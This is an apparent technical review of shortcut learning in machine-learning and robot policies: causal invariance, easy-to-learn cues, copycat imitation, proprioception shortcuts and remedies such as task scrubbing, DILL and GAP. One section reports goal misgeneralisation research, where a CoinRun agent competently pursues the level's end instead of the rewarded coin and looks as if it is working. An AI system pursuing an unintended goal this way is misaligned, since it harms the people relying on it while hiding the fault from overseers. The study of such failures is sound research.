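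A small labelled sample from the new environment can help a designer choose which inputs to keep. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, consider a designer who has such a sample, plenty of training data, and a list of possibly stable sets of inputs. In their skin cancer example, a symptom may or may not have the same relation to the disease in a new population. If the relation is the same, a model should use the symptom along with the causes.

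For linear prediction, they show that the number of new examples needed to pick the best set grows in proportion to 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap in error between the best set and its rivals. Leaving constants aside, a gap of 0.5 takes a handful of examples and a gap of 0.01 takes hundreds. No method can reliably do better. Since large shifts produce large gaps, causal knowledge is most useful after a large shift. When the gap is too small to detect, choosing the wrong set adds little error.

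### What it takes to do well under many shifts

A low worst-case error is a modest aim, since an agent can achieve it while doing much worse than possible in most conditions. Regret is the gap between an agent's performance and the best possible performance in the same conditions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that any agent with low regret across a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. The model is exact if the agent has no regret. Researchers already knew the converse, that an agent with a causal model can use it to find low-regret policies after a shift.

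The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's policies. The robot's estimates of weight give a simple picture of how this is possible. If the robot knows the calibration γ, its best estimate puts a weight of 1/(1 + γ²) on the water and γ/(1 + γ²) on the scale:

| Calibration γ | Weight on water | Weight on scale | Lowest possible error | Error with water alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
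| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

Dividing the weight a zero-regret robot gives the scale by the weight it gives the water yields γ, so anyone who saw both weights in each kitchen could work out how the cup's weight affects each scale. The robot that uses only water has the best worst-case error, but its regret is 0.8 at γ = 2. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' theorem supports choosing that robot, but low regret requires keeping the scale and adjusting how much the robot relies on it in each kitchen.

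An agent can still have low regret after discarding some inputs. The robot loses nothing by ignoring the colour of the wall if no shift in the set makes the colour useful. If it has discarded an input that some shift makes useful, it will have regret under that shift, but it may have none under the shift that occurs. The theorem also doesn't imply that training in one kitchen will produce a causal model, or show how the robot would find out that the scale had changed. The robot could find out by weighing a few cups of known weight, but only if it still receives the scale's reading.

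## Reliance on the cue that is easiest to learn

When two cues agree throughout training, the learning algorithm determines which one a network relies on, and it is often the one that is easier to extract. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls this shortcut learning, and defines a shortcut as a rule that works on new examples from the training conditions but fails under changed conditions in which the intended rule would still work. An overfitted rule fails even on new examples from the training conditions.

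Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. A convolutional network, a standard type for images, would have avoided this particular shortcut because of its design. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a shortcut taken by rats, which seemed to tell the walls of a maze apart by colour but used the smell of the paint.

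### Why an easier cue can beat a more accurate one

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two properties of a cue in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Its predictivity is how often the cue alone gives the right answer. Its availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the inputs.

To vary a cue's predictiveness and availability independently, they generated data in which the right answer y is +1 or −1 and each cue equals yμ plus noise with variance 1. A larger μ makes the sign of the cue match y more often (85% of the time for μ = 1.04 and 90% for μ = 1.28). They then multiplied each cue by a scale factor and spread it over 100 inputs. A larger scale factor makes a cue more available without adding information about y, so it does not affect an ideal classifier.

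The core cue was right 90% of the time. When the shortcut cue was equally accurate but larger in scale, trained networks relied on it more than an ideal classifier would. If its scale was large enough, they preferred it even when it was less accurate. This bias grew with the number of layers. Linear networks showed little of it, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Similarly, when the cues were the colours of a circle and a square, an image classifier favoured the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was less reliable.

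Gradient descent favours large inputs because they produce large updates. Suppose an agent has to estimate Y, which has mean 0 and variance 1, from a core cue C = Y + noise with variance 0.25 and a shortcut cue S = Y + noise with variance 1. Here C is the more accurate cue, but S reaches the network in units that make its numbers ten times larger. Write the estimate as aC + b(10S), and let B = 10b be the effective weight on S. With step size α, the average updates are

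a ← a + α(1 − 1.25a − B)
B ← B + 100α(1 − a − 2B)

The factor is 100 because the larger input makes each update to b ten times larger and makes any given change in b affect the output ten times as much.

If both weights start at zero and α = 0.001, after 20 steps B is about 0.49 and a is about 0.01. The best weights are a = 2/3 and B = 1/6, but a takes about 900 steps to get halfway to its best value and about 6,000 to come within 1% of it. An agent whose training stops early therefore relies on the less accurate cue.

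Longer training corrects this only if the shortcut leaves some error. If C and S instead both equal Y exactly, the error reaches zero when a + B = 1, and the weights stop changing. Because B grew 100 times as fast as a, a ends at about 0.01 and B at about 0.99, and further training doesn't change them.

In classification, a network may rely on a shortcut even if the shortcut does not always predict the label. An example that the network already classifies correctly and confidently produces almost no update, so few examples remain that could raise the weight of a cue that is slower to learn. Hermann and colleagues cite an analysis by Pezeshki and colleagues in which networks trained with the standard classification loss learn some of the predictive features and miss others.

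Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer, using several approximations. With linear units, scale did not bias the network towards either cue. With rectified linear units, a common nonlinear type, the network was more sensitive to whichever cue had the larger product of scale and μ. For the cues above, this means a cue that is right 85% of the time outweighs one that is right 90% of the time once its scale is about 1.24 times as large. The rule does not show how large the bias is in practice.

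Classifiers trained on photographs can develop the same bias. One that learned to recognise types of bird relied on the background more than was justified by how accurately the background predicted the type. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved the results for birds pictured against scenery that didn't match their type.

### How robot datasets tie tasks to scenes

Robot policies often learn from data in which the scene predicts the task. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) analysed 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of independently gathered datasets that contains more than a million robot episodes. Images within each dataset vary far less than those in datasets used to train vision models, partly because scenes and viewpoints are hard to change between recordings. Images from different datasets barely overlap,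 and only 165 of the 182,158 tasks occur in more than one dataset.

A policy can therefore use the background to infer which dataset a scene resembles, and so which tasks are likely. Xing and colleagues instructed three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the datasets. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another dataset. Instructions also differ less between datasets than images do. Xing and colleagues suggest that networks learn the larger visual differences first, much as they favour a cue with a larger scale.

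A short calculation shows how the structure of the data matters. Let u be something the task depends on, such as the instruction, and v something irrelevant, such as the viewpoint. Suppose there are two equally large datasets with no instructions or viewpoints in common, and u and v are independent within each. The viewpoint then reveals which dataset an episode comes from, and nothing more about the instruction, so u and v share exactly 1 bit of information. Xing and colleagues divide this shared information, I(u, v), by the average of the total uncertainties H(u) and H(v):

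2·I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (D + 4)

D is the sum of the uncertainties in u and v within each of the two datasets, in bits. With one instruction and one viewpoint per dataset, D = 0 and the ratio is 1, so the viewpoint determines the instruction. With five equally common instructions per dataset, D is about 4.6 and the ratio is 0.46. The viewpoint still provides 1 bit, but that only narrows ten instructions to five, and the policy must use something else to choose among them. The 1 bit shrinks only if the datasets overlap, for example when an instruction occurs with both viewpoints.

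Xing and colleagues' simulations were mostly consistent with this. They trained three policies on two groups of LIBERO tasks, each shown from its own range of viewpoints, and then swapped the ranges. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced shortcut use in all three, and success rose above zero. Adding more object positions to each group helped the two policies that received instructions but not the one that received only images.

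More variety in the training data can also lower performance if the variation is tied to the task. Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each of ten tasks its own viewpoint, so every viewpoint now identified a single task. The success rate of MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model, dropped to zero on the swapped tests.

### What robots do when the cues conflict

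*When Listening Becomes Easier* compares how several vision-language-action models respond to the same conflict. The researchers trained each model on two LIBERO tasks, in which the robot picks up a bowl from one of two places, and always showed each task from its own viewpoint. They then tested each of the four combinations of instruction and viewpoint 40 times. In a second simulator, the robot had to place a block on a mat to its left or right. During training, the background was always brown when the instruction was "left" and white when it was "right".

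The table gives percentages averaged over three training runs. "Trained" is the success rate with the combinations from training, and "crossed" is the rate with the cues swapped. "Wrong task" is the share of crossed attempts in which the robot tried to do the task that went with the viewpoint or background.

| Model | Viewpoint: trained | Crossed | Wrong task | Background: trained | Crossed | Wrong task |
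|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70 | 0 | 99 | 94 | 0 | 100 |
| π0.5 | 66 | 0 | 100 | 97 | 0 | 100 |
| MiniVLA | 50 | 0 | 100 | – | – | – |
| SmolVLA | 62 | 10 | 0 | 98 | 5 | 0 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37 | 4 | 45 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 34 | 4 | 17 | 95 | 0 | 100 |

π0 succeeded 70% of the time with the viewpoints from training but never with crossed viewpoints, where it went for the wrong bowl position in 99% of attempts.

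All the models in each test learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone cannot explain the differences between them. SmolVLA never attempted the wrong task in either simulator. SmolVLA-V1 is the same model with an earlier vision-language part. SmolVLA-VLM keeps the newer one, but its action-producing part starts from random weights instead of weights pretrained on other robot data. Either change was enough to raise the wrong-task rate in the background test from 0 to 100%. A stronger vision-language model did not necessarily help. A version of SmolVLA built around Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best average benchmark score of the vision-language models the researchers tried, often took the shortcut.

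They also ran a physical test that closely matches the cup robot. A two-armed robot had to put a cup on the left or right target, as instructed, after training in which purple cups always went left and green cups always went right. SmolVLA followed 77.5% of the crossed instructions, which reversed this pairing, and never attempted the wrong task, so a robot trained this way does not always sort by colour. When the researchers repeated the training with a blue towel behind the purple cups, SmolVLA followed only 47.5%. SmolVLA-V1 fell from 57.5% to zero and attempted the wrong task every time. These figures come from one training run per condition, with 40 crossed attempts each.

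### Failing to act and competently doing the wrong task

SmolVLA and π0 both failed most of the crossed viewpoint tests, but SmolVLA usually failed without attempting the wrong task, whereas π0 attempted it directly. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) distinguishes these two kinds of failure in reinforcement learning agents. An agent with a capability failure no longer does anything useful, while one with goal misgeneralisation keeps its skills but acts as if pursuing something other than the reward it was trained on.

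Langosco and colleagues' main example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the levels varied, so the agent learned to handle unfamiliar obstacles, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently. An earlier account, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), suggests that the agent learned this policy because moving as far right as possible is a simple pattern of action.

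Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end by letting it pass through the wall. It kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. But its critic, the network that predicts future reward, assigned the highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. The actor, which chooses the agent's actions, and the critic had therefore learned different shortcuts from the same rewards.

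The shortcut can also be a visual feature. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time, though its training had not favoured colour over shape.

Classifying such failures requires some way to tell whether an agent is pursuing a goal. Langosco and colleagues compare p_agt(τ), the average probability of the path τ that the agent takes under agents that pursue various possible rewards, with p_dev(τ), its average probability under policies that pursue none. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little reward but p_agt(τ) is larger on average than p_dev(τ).

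They tested this on a small grid in which any open square could be the goal. The values below are negative logarithms, so the smaller number in each row marks the better explanation:

| Behaviour | Pursues a reward | Pursues none |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal's old position | 14.1 | 30 |
| Gets stuck after starting somewhere new | 72 | 69 |

The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and a useful list of possible goals is hard to write. The robot studies use a simpler test, which is to record which task the robot attempts.

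Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than a failure of capability, because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. It may also be harder to notice, because a robot that smoothly puts a cup on the wrong side looks as if it is working, while one that freezes is obviously broken.

### Changing the training data

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and more randomisation reduced it further. One reader of jbkjr and Langosco's post estimated from its graph that randomising 2% of the levels cut these failures to about a third. The coin earned the reward in every level, so any level with the coin away from the end made it a better cue than the end of the level. In the earlier two-cue problem, the shortcut was the more accurate cue, and reversing it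 in a tenth of the examples removed only part of the error.

A few exceptions to the easier cue may not be enough to stop an agent from relying on it, even when the core cue is perfect. In another maze, the reward was a piece of cheese that always lay in the top right corner during training. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location had become less accurate than the sight of the cheese.

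Robot designers can add demonstrations that connect separate parts of a dataset. Xing and colleagues trained π0 on a real robot with two target objects, each paired with one of two camera positions. When they swapped the cameras, the robot succeeded 20% of the time. They then added demonstrations with a third target object, recorded from both positions. The success rate with swapped cameras rose to 75% and the shortcut behaviour disappeared, although the new demonstrations did not include the original two tasks from the swapped positions.

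Generated images can replace some of the missing recordings. When Xing and colleagues used an image model to render each episode from the other camera position, success on the swapped tests reached 55%. In other experiments, they edited images to swap objects between scenes. This reduced the shortcut score, where 1 means complete reliance on the shortcut, from 0.8 to 0.25 on a real robot, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation.

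Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, used a video model to change the backgrounds and lighting in robot recordings. They found that adding some of these videos to the training data made policies more robust, but adding too many made training less stable. Their method chooses the proportion of generated videos by analysing the mixed dataset before training, and they report that it improved success rates under changed conditions by over 54%.

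Another approach is to rebalance the existing demonstrations, which *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2025) does by removing those that contribute most to failure. It runs the trained policy and scores each run +1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action in those runs, it estimates how the action's probability would change if a particular demonstration had slightly more weight in training. Multiplying these effects by the scores and averaging them gives each demonstration's estimated influence on success. *CUPID* then removes the demonstrations with the lowest values and retrains the policy.

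In their bookshelf test, a robot had to pull out a book horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. Both movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but horizontal pulls occurred more often in front of a white background. When they tested the robot in front of that background, it often pulled horizontally even when this made the upper book fall, and it succeeded in 11 of 25 attempts (44%). After the filtering, which mainly removed horizontal pulls in front of white, it succeeded in 21 of 25 (84%).

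An alternative method, which trains classifiers to distinguish successful from failed runs, seemed to identify the stacked book as the cause of failure instead of the background. The book was present when the robot failed, but it didn't cause the failure. Agia and colleagues' method avoids this mistake by tracing the robot's actions back to the demonstrations that produced them.

Filtering works only if the cues conflict in some demonstrations. If every horizontal pull had been in front of white and every vertical pull in front of another colour, there would have been no such demonstrations to keep. Filtering also requires test runs in which the shortcut causes failures, so the designer already has to know which conditions to test.

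### Making the picture a less stable guide

A designer who cannot collect new data can change how the network learns. *When Listening Becomes Easier* introduces task scrubbing, which makes it harder for a policy to infer the task from the picture. Each training step works as follows:

1. The visual part of the model turns the camera images into a set of vectors, and the method averages them.
2. A small classifier uses this average to predict which task the episode shows.
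3. The training algorithm adjusts the classifier to improve its predictions.
4. The algorithm adjusts the visual part in the opposite direction, to make the classifier's predictions worse. This is called gradient reversal.
5. At the same time, the policy learns to reproduce the demonstrated actions as usual.

A number w sets the strength of the reversed signal relative to the ordinary action loss. If the visual part is frozen, the designer has to add a small trainable layer that the signal can change. The finished robot doesn't need the classifier.

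Scrubbing leaves task information in the picture. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below during training, but a new linear classifier trained afterwards could still identify the task. The researchers' explanation is that the policy learns to rely on the instruction because it stays stable during training, while the visual signs of the task keep changing.

They compared scrubbing with a penalty on attention. The penalty adds to the loss the average attention weight that the model's action-producing part gives to the image. The table shows average results for the viewpoint test over three training runs, in percent:

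| Model | Scrubbing: trained | Crossed | Wrong task | Penalty: trained | Crossed | Wrong task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 74 | 73 | 0 | 67 | 67 | 0 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 66 | 64 | 0 | 59 | 56 | 0 |
| π0 | 69 | 48 | 0 | 57 | 3 | 68 |
| π0.5 | 45 | 28 | 28 | 50 | 0 | 79 |

Scrubbing raised π0's crossed success from 0% to 48% and left its success with the trained combinations almost unchanged. With π0.5, it worked in two of the three training runs, but in the other the robot still attempted the wrong task about 90% of the time. Average success with the trained combinations fell from 66% to 45%, and in the background test it fell from 97% to 57%. On the physical cup task, SmolVLA and SmolVLA-V1 followed 87.5% to 100% of crossed instructions after scrubbing.

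These results probably overstate what a designer could achieve without crossed tests, because the researchers chose w separately for each model and task, partly by maximising crossed success in one training run. They have no reliable way to choose w from the training conditions alone. They also tested scrubbing with only two tasks at a time, and the method needs a task label for every episode.

Scrubbing also assumes that the instruction is the right cue, so it would make the cup robot worse for an owner who wants cups sorted by colour.

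The attention penalty raised the researchers' measure of the instruction's relative influence above 90% in every model. It worked almost as well as scrubbing for the two SmolVLA models but failed for π0 and π0.5. They conclude that the amount of attention is an incomplete measure of how information flows through a network. A small attention weight can still pass on a strong signal, just as a nearly closed mask can. Information from the picture may also reach the actions indirectly, if the vectors that represent the instruction already contain some of it.

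### Learning what stays the same across views

Kim and colleagues developed a method called DILL to fix the policy that did the wrong task when they swapped its left and right views. It first trains two video encoders on altered copies of robot recordings. The task encoder learns to give similar outputs for the same clip even when the viewpoint, background, camera or image quality changes. The domain encoder learns to give similar outputs for different clips with the same alteration. An extra loss discourages correlations between the two encoders' outputs.

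The policy then learns to predict the task encoder's output for the next stretch of video. It chooses actions using this prediction and a summary of the current picture, which training keeps as separate as possible from the domain encoder's output. The robot does not need either encoder after training.

Kim and colleagues tested parts of the method separately. Their shortcut score measures how far the policy does the task associated with the view instead of the one in the instruction:

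| Policy | Success with swapped views | Shortcut score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 0% | 0.73 |
| Predicts the output of an ordinary video encoder | 0% | 0.65 |
| Predicts the task encoder's output | 44% | 0.06 |
| Full DILL | 58% | 0.05 |

Predicting the future did little by itself, and a real-robot test suggests that it isn't needed to remove the shortcut. When Kim and colleagues replaced the future target with the task encoder's output for the present, the robot followed 83.3% of instructions with swapped cues, compared with 80.2% for full DILL and 29.7% for ordinary imitation. The robot didn't take the shortcut with either version of DILL. Predicting the future raised average success under other visual changes by about 5 percentage points, but the results varied by a similar amount.

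Training on altered images does not by itself explain DILL's robustness. Kim and colleagues trained an ordinary imitation policy on the same altered data, and it did about as well as DILL on the original LIBERO tasks (82.0% success against DILL's 81.6%). Under the LIBERO-Plus changes to cameras, lighting, backgrounds and image noise, the ordinary policy averaged 38.2% success, while DILL averaged 69.1%. OpenVLA-OFT did much better than either on the original tasks, at 95.3%, but averaged 57.7% under the same changes.

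DILL depends on the designer's choice of which visual differences to treat as irrelevant. Kim and colleagues warn that a background may be irrelevant in one task and important in another, so too much invariance can remove information the robot needs. Their alterations also don't cover other possible shortcuts, including object layouts, the wording of instructions and the robot's starting state. If the arm always started further left for one task than for another, a policy could still infer the task from the arm's joint angles.

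## Reliance on the agent's own state and past actions

A robot's joint angles can reveal both which task it is doing and how far the task has progressed, which in a demonstration is often enough to predict the next movement. Speed readings, the last command and a short sequence of camera images can do the same. Unlike the colour of a cup, these inputs depend on the agent's own behaviour. In training they reflect what a skilled demonstrator has just done, but when the agent acts alone they reflect its own recent actions, including its mistakes.

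### Why the last action predicts the next one

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. In a recording of 100 steps, a policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only once, when the light changes, so it is 99% accurate. On the road, however, it would never set off. They call this the copycat problem and expect it when the demonstrator's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from its inputs. The policy doesn't have to receive those actions directly, since two consecutive pictures show whether the car is moving.

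A small calculation shows how misleading the training score can be. Suppose the right command A has mean 0 and variance 1 and changes slowly, so that each command is 0.99 times the last one plus a random change. A camera shows A plus noise with variance 0.25. Training picks the weights that minimise the squared error on the demonstrations, where the last command is always the demonstrator's. When the agent acts alone, the last command is its own:

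| Inputs | Error on demonstrations | Error when acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.200 | 0.20 |
| Last command and camera | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Last command | 0.020 | 1.00 |

With both inputs, training gives the last command a weight of 0.92 and the camera 0.07. Those weights are right only if the last command was correct. Weights of about 0.75 and 0.24 would do worse on the demonstrations but halve the error in use, to 0.06.

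Dropping the camera raises the training error by only 0.0015, so a network gets little training signal to use the pictures. Without them, though, its command fades to zero and stays there. Recording more often makes this worse. If each command is 0.999 times the last, the policy with both inputs has a training error of 0.002, but its error in use is still about 0.11. The model also assumes that a mistake doesn't change which command is right next, but on a real road it does, so errors can also compound.

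### More information, worse driving

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, had already described the wider problem. In their illustration, a camera in a car sees both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that learns from these pictures brakes when the light is on. It matches the recordings well, but it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only once the car is braking. The same network drives well if someone covers the dashboard. This is causal confusion: the policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action without causing it.

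"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tested how seeing the previous action affects a policy trained on demonstrations, using two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the "confounded" version of each task, the policy also received the previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the picture, while in the "original" version it did not. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same, and all the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. When the policies acted alone, the confounded ones either needed many more demonstrations to do equally well or never caught up. In Pong, the confounded policy predicted the held-out actions better but scored lower in the game.

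The extra input can also be a natural one, such as a car's past positions. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Dequan Wang and others in the video game GTA V that compared a driving policy given this history with one that wasn't. The policy with the history predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 (lower is better), but when driving in the game it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

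Their remedy is to search for the right inputs by letting the policy act:

1. Train one network under random masks. Each mask G contains a 0 or a 1 for every input, and the network receives both the masked inputs and the mask, so π_G(x) = f(x ⊙ G, G).
2. Pick a mask, run the policy with it for one episode and record the total reward.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the reward from the mask, which gives each input a score.
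4. Pick new masks that favour inputs with high scores, and repeat. At the end, keep the most probable mask.

Masks that pass the previous action lead to poor rewards, so the search learns to block it. Fourteen inputs give 16,384 possible masks, but each input has its own score, so the search doesn't have to try them all. On the two control tasks, it found the true causes and came close to the original policy's reward within tens of episodes. Another version queries an expert for the right action in situations where the chosen action varies most across masks. It also worked on the control tasks but not on the Atari games.

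The search needs each input to represent one thing. For the games, de Haan and colleagues first had to compress each picture into 30 or 50 numbers, which itself reduced performance somewhat. When they mixed the inputs of a control task, the search did worse. Besides the demonstrations, the search needs rewards or access to an expert. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, avoid the need for either by varying the system's starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks an input that influences the expert, but they applied it only to two simple control systems.

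### Removing only the part that copies

Wen and colleagues tested whether policies copied their own past actions in six simulated bodies. The policies saw joint positions from the last two steps but no velocities, so they needed both steps to tell how the body was moving. For each policy, the researchers trained a second network to predict the policy's next action from its previous nine. The policies' actions were more predictable than the expert's in all six cases, and the policies with the most predictable actions tended to get the lowest rewards. One simulated walker kept its right knee straight and fell over. Some policies for a simplified, two-legged cheetah never started moving.

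Yet the history helped in five of the six tasks, in line with the calculation above, so removing it would have discarded information the policies needed. Wen and colleagues instead remove information about the previous action from the network's internal features, except for what the next action already provides. A second network is trained to predict the previous action from the features and the correct next action, while training adjusts the features to make that prediction fail. The method also penalises the first network for passing on unneeded information.

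This raised the average reward from 293 to 1,086 for a one-legged hopper and from 592 to 1,296 for the walker. The experts earned 1,780 and 2,428. On the hopper, a version without the information penalty had about ten times the squared error of the ordinary policy on held-out demonstrations but earned more than twice the reward, so choosing the policy with the lower error would have been a mistake. The method worked much less well with images, where the gain was not significant.

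### Copying in current policies

A policy that copies its previous action can still fail completely. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a simulated drone to fly through forests by imitating an expert on about 5.5 million frames. Its median error on held-out frames was 0.02 m/s, but it failed all 60 of its test missions. To find out why, Lee replaced one input at a time with the same input from another frame. Replacing the last command changed the drone's new command by a median of 0.85 m/s, compared with 0.01 m/s for the camera image or the goal.

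Lee then trained a policy without the last command, but it copied the measured velocity instead and also failed every mission. A later policy, trained with additional corrections from the expert, received neither input. It did respond to the image and the goal, but it imitated the expert less accurately and completed only 13% of 180 missions. Some information about the last command still reached it through another part of the network.

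Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, found the opposite problem in diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually refining random noise. These policies often miss real dependencies between past and future actions. To correct this, they train the policy to predict its past actions along with its future ones, which pushes it to keep the kind of information that Wen and colleagues remove. They report that their full method tripled performance with long histories. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) did not always find a benefit from predicting past actions. It traced some of the improvement to another part of the method, which freezes the image-processing network after training it on short histories.

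Performance also seems to depend on how much history the model receives. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, trained versions of π0.5 on 20 simulated multi-stage kitchen tasks. When they fed the robot's state directly to the part that produces actions, success rose from 28.2% with only the current state to 39.0% with the last eight states. Eight copies of the current state gave 30.8%, so most of the gain came from the history itself. On simpler tasks, where they tried up to 96 past states, long histories hurt performance, especially for knobs and switches. Most of these comparisons rest on one training run. *BPP* (2026) avoids long histories by using a vision-language model to pick a few meaningful past moments.

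### A pen on a higher table

Even without any history, a robot's current position can be a shortcut. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, trained π0 to pick up a pen and put it in a holder, using demonstrations from a table 80 cm high. They then tested it at two other heights. The table shows successes out of 30:

| Policy | 72 cm | 80 cm (training) | 90 cm |
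|---|---|---|---|
| With proprioception | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| With the height reading corrected by hand | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| With noise added to the height reading in training | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| Without proprioception | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Without proprioception, wider wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The second row shows that the reading caused the failure. The pictures still came from the new tables, but shifting the reading alone to match the table height restored every success. In training, the gripper always had to reach the same height, so the policy could learn that height instead of using the pictures to locate the pen.

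Removing proprioception worked under two conditions. The first is that the policy commands movements relative to the gripper's current position, such as "2 cm down". If the table is higher, the wrist camera's image is the same once the gripper is equally far above it, and the same relative movement is correct. This isn't true of absolute target positions, or of relative joint angles, because the same change in a joint moves the gripper differently in different poses. For example, pivoting a one-metre arm upwards by 5° raises its tip by 8.7 cm if it starts horizontal, but by only 4.0 cm if it starts at 60°. With any of these alternatives, the policy without proprioception always succeeded in the training setup but never at a new height or with the holder moved.

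The second condition is that the cameras show everything the task needs. The robot normally had one overhead camera and one wrist camera with a view of 87° by 58°. For the wider view, it had two wrist cameras, above and below the gripper, that each covered 120° by 120°. Zhao, Lu and colleagues cropped or masked these pictures to test narrower views. The table gives success rates without proprioception, in percent:

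| Wrist cameras | Overhead camera | New table heights | Holder moved 5 or 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 22 | 13 |
| One, normal | Yes | 87 | 27 |
| Two, normal | Yes | 92 | 40 |
| Two, wide | Yes | 98 | 58 |
| Two, wide | No | 100 | 100 |

The best policy had no overhead camera. The overhead camera stays still, so its picture changes when the table or the holder moves, while a wrist camera moves with the gripper and can return to a familiar view. At a table height of 100 cm, the policy with the overhead camera always failed and the one without it always succeeded. When the holder was moved by 20 cm, the success rate was 0% with the overhead camera and 80% without it. The overhead camera hurt performance when there were two good wrist cameras, though it helped when there were none.

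The same pattern appeared in two other types of policy and in harder tasks. In a shirt-folding test that moved the robot's arms by 15 cm, removing proprioception raised the success rate from 18% to 83%, though it made little difference in the training conditions. Policies without proprioception also needed fewer demonstrations and adapted faster to a different robot.

The evidence is limited because the demonstrations came from one table height and one holder position, which made the robot's own position an unusually good guide to the right movement. Zhao, Lu and colleagues also warn that a policy that relies only on vision may need further training when the background changes. In a two-armed robot, an unfamiliar view from the idle arm's camera occasionally made that arm move.

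### Keeping proprioception but slowing what the network learns from it

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, also found that adding proprioception made policies worse, but they wanted to keep its benefits for precise movement. They first tested when it does harm by having a vision-only policy carry out a simulated assembly task, except for ten steps in which a policy with both inputs chose the actions. The switch made little difference while the arm was moving steadily, but noticeably reduced success when the motion was changing, as when the robot had to locate the base or fit the parts together.

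Their explanation comes from how the network learns. Let f_s be the features it extracts from proprioception and f_v those from the pictures. The predicted action is

â = (ψ_s(f_s) + ψ_v(f_v)) · W + b

where ψ_s and ψ_v are separate sets of weights, and W and b are shared. If a is the demonstrated action and ω_v stands for the weights of the visual part, the gradient of the squared error is

∂L/∂ω_v = 2(â − a) · ∂â/∂f_v · ∂f_v/∂ω_v

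The first factor is the remaining error. If proprioception has already reduced it by 90%, the visual part gets only a tenth of the update it would have received. Proprioception tends to reduce the error first because closing the gripper changes one proprioceptive reading a lot but only a few pixels in the image. But joint readings contain no information about where an object is, which the robot needs most when it has to find its next target.

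Lu and colleagues' method, called GAP, works as follows:

1. Describe the robot's motion by the changes in the gripper's position, rotation and opening.
2. Divide each demonstration into stretches in which the motion keeps the same direction.
3. Train a small recurrent network to estimate ρ, the probability that a given step falls in a transition between two stretches.
4. While training the policy, shrink the gradient for the proprioceptive part when ρ is high. The visual part learns as usual.

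They do this for the first 50 of 100 passes through the data. The finished policy still receives proprioception at full strength.

The table gives my averages of their results over eight simulated tasks and their totals for six real ones:

| Policy | Simulated tasks | Real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vision only | 73% | 76 of 120 |
| Vision and proprioception | 63% | 52 of 120 |
| The same, with proprioception hidden at random in training | 73% | 70 of 120 |
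| The same, with GAP | 81% | 99 of 120 |

GAP also beat vision alone when objects started in places that training had not covered, for example by 88% to 78% on the assembly task. To check whether the visual part had improved, Lu and colleagues froze it and trained a new policy on its output alone. Success on the assembly task was 74% with GAP and 61% without it.

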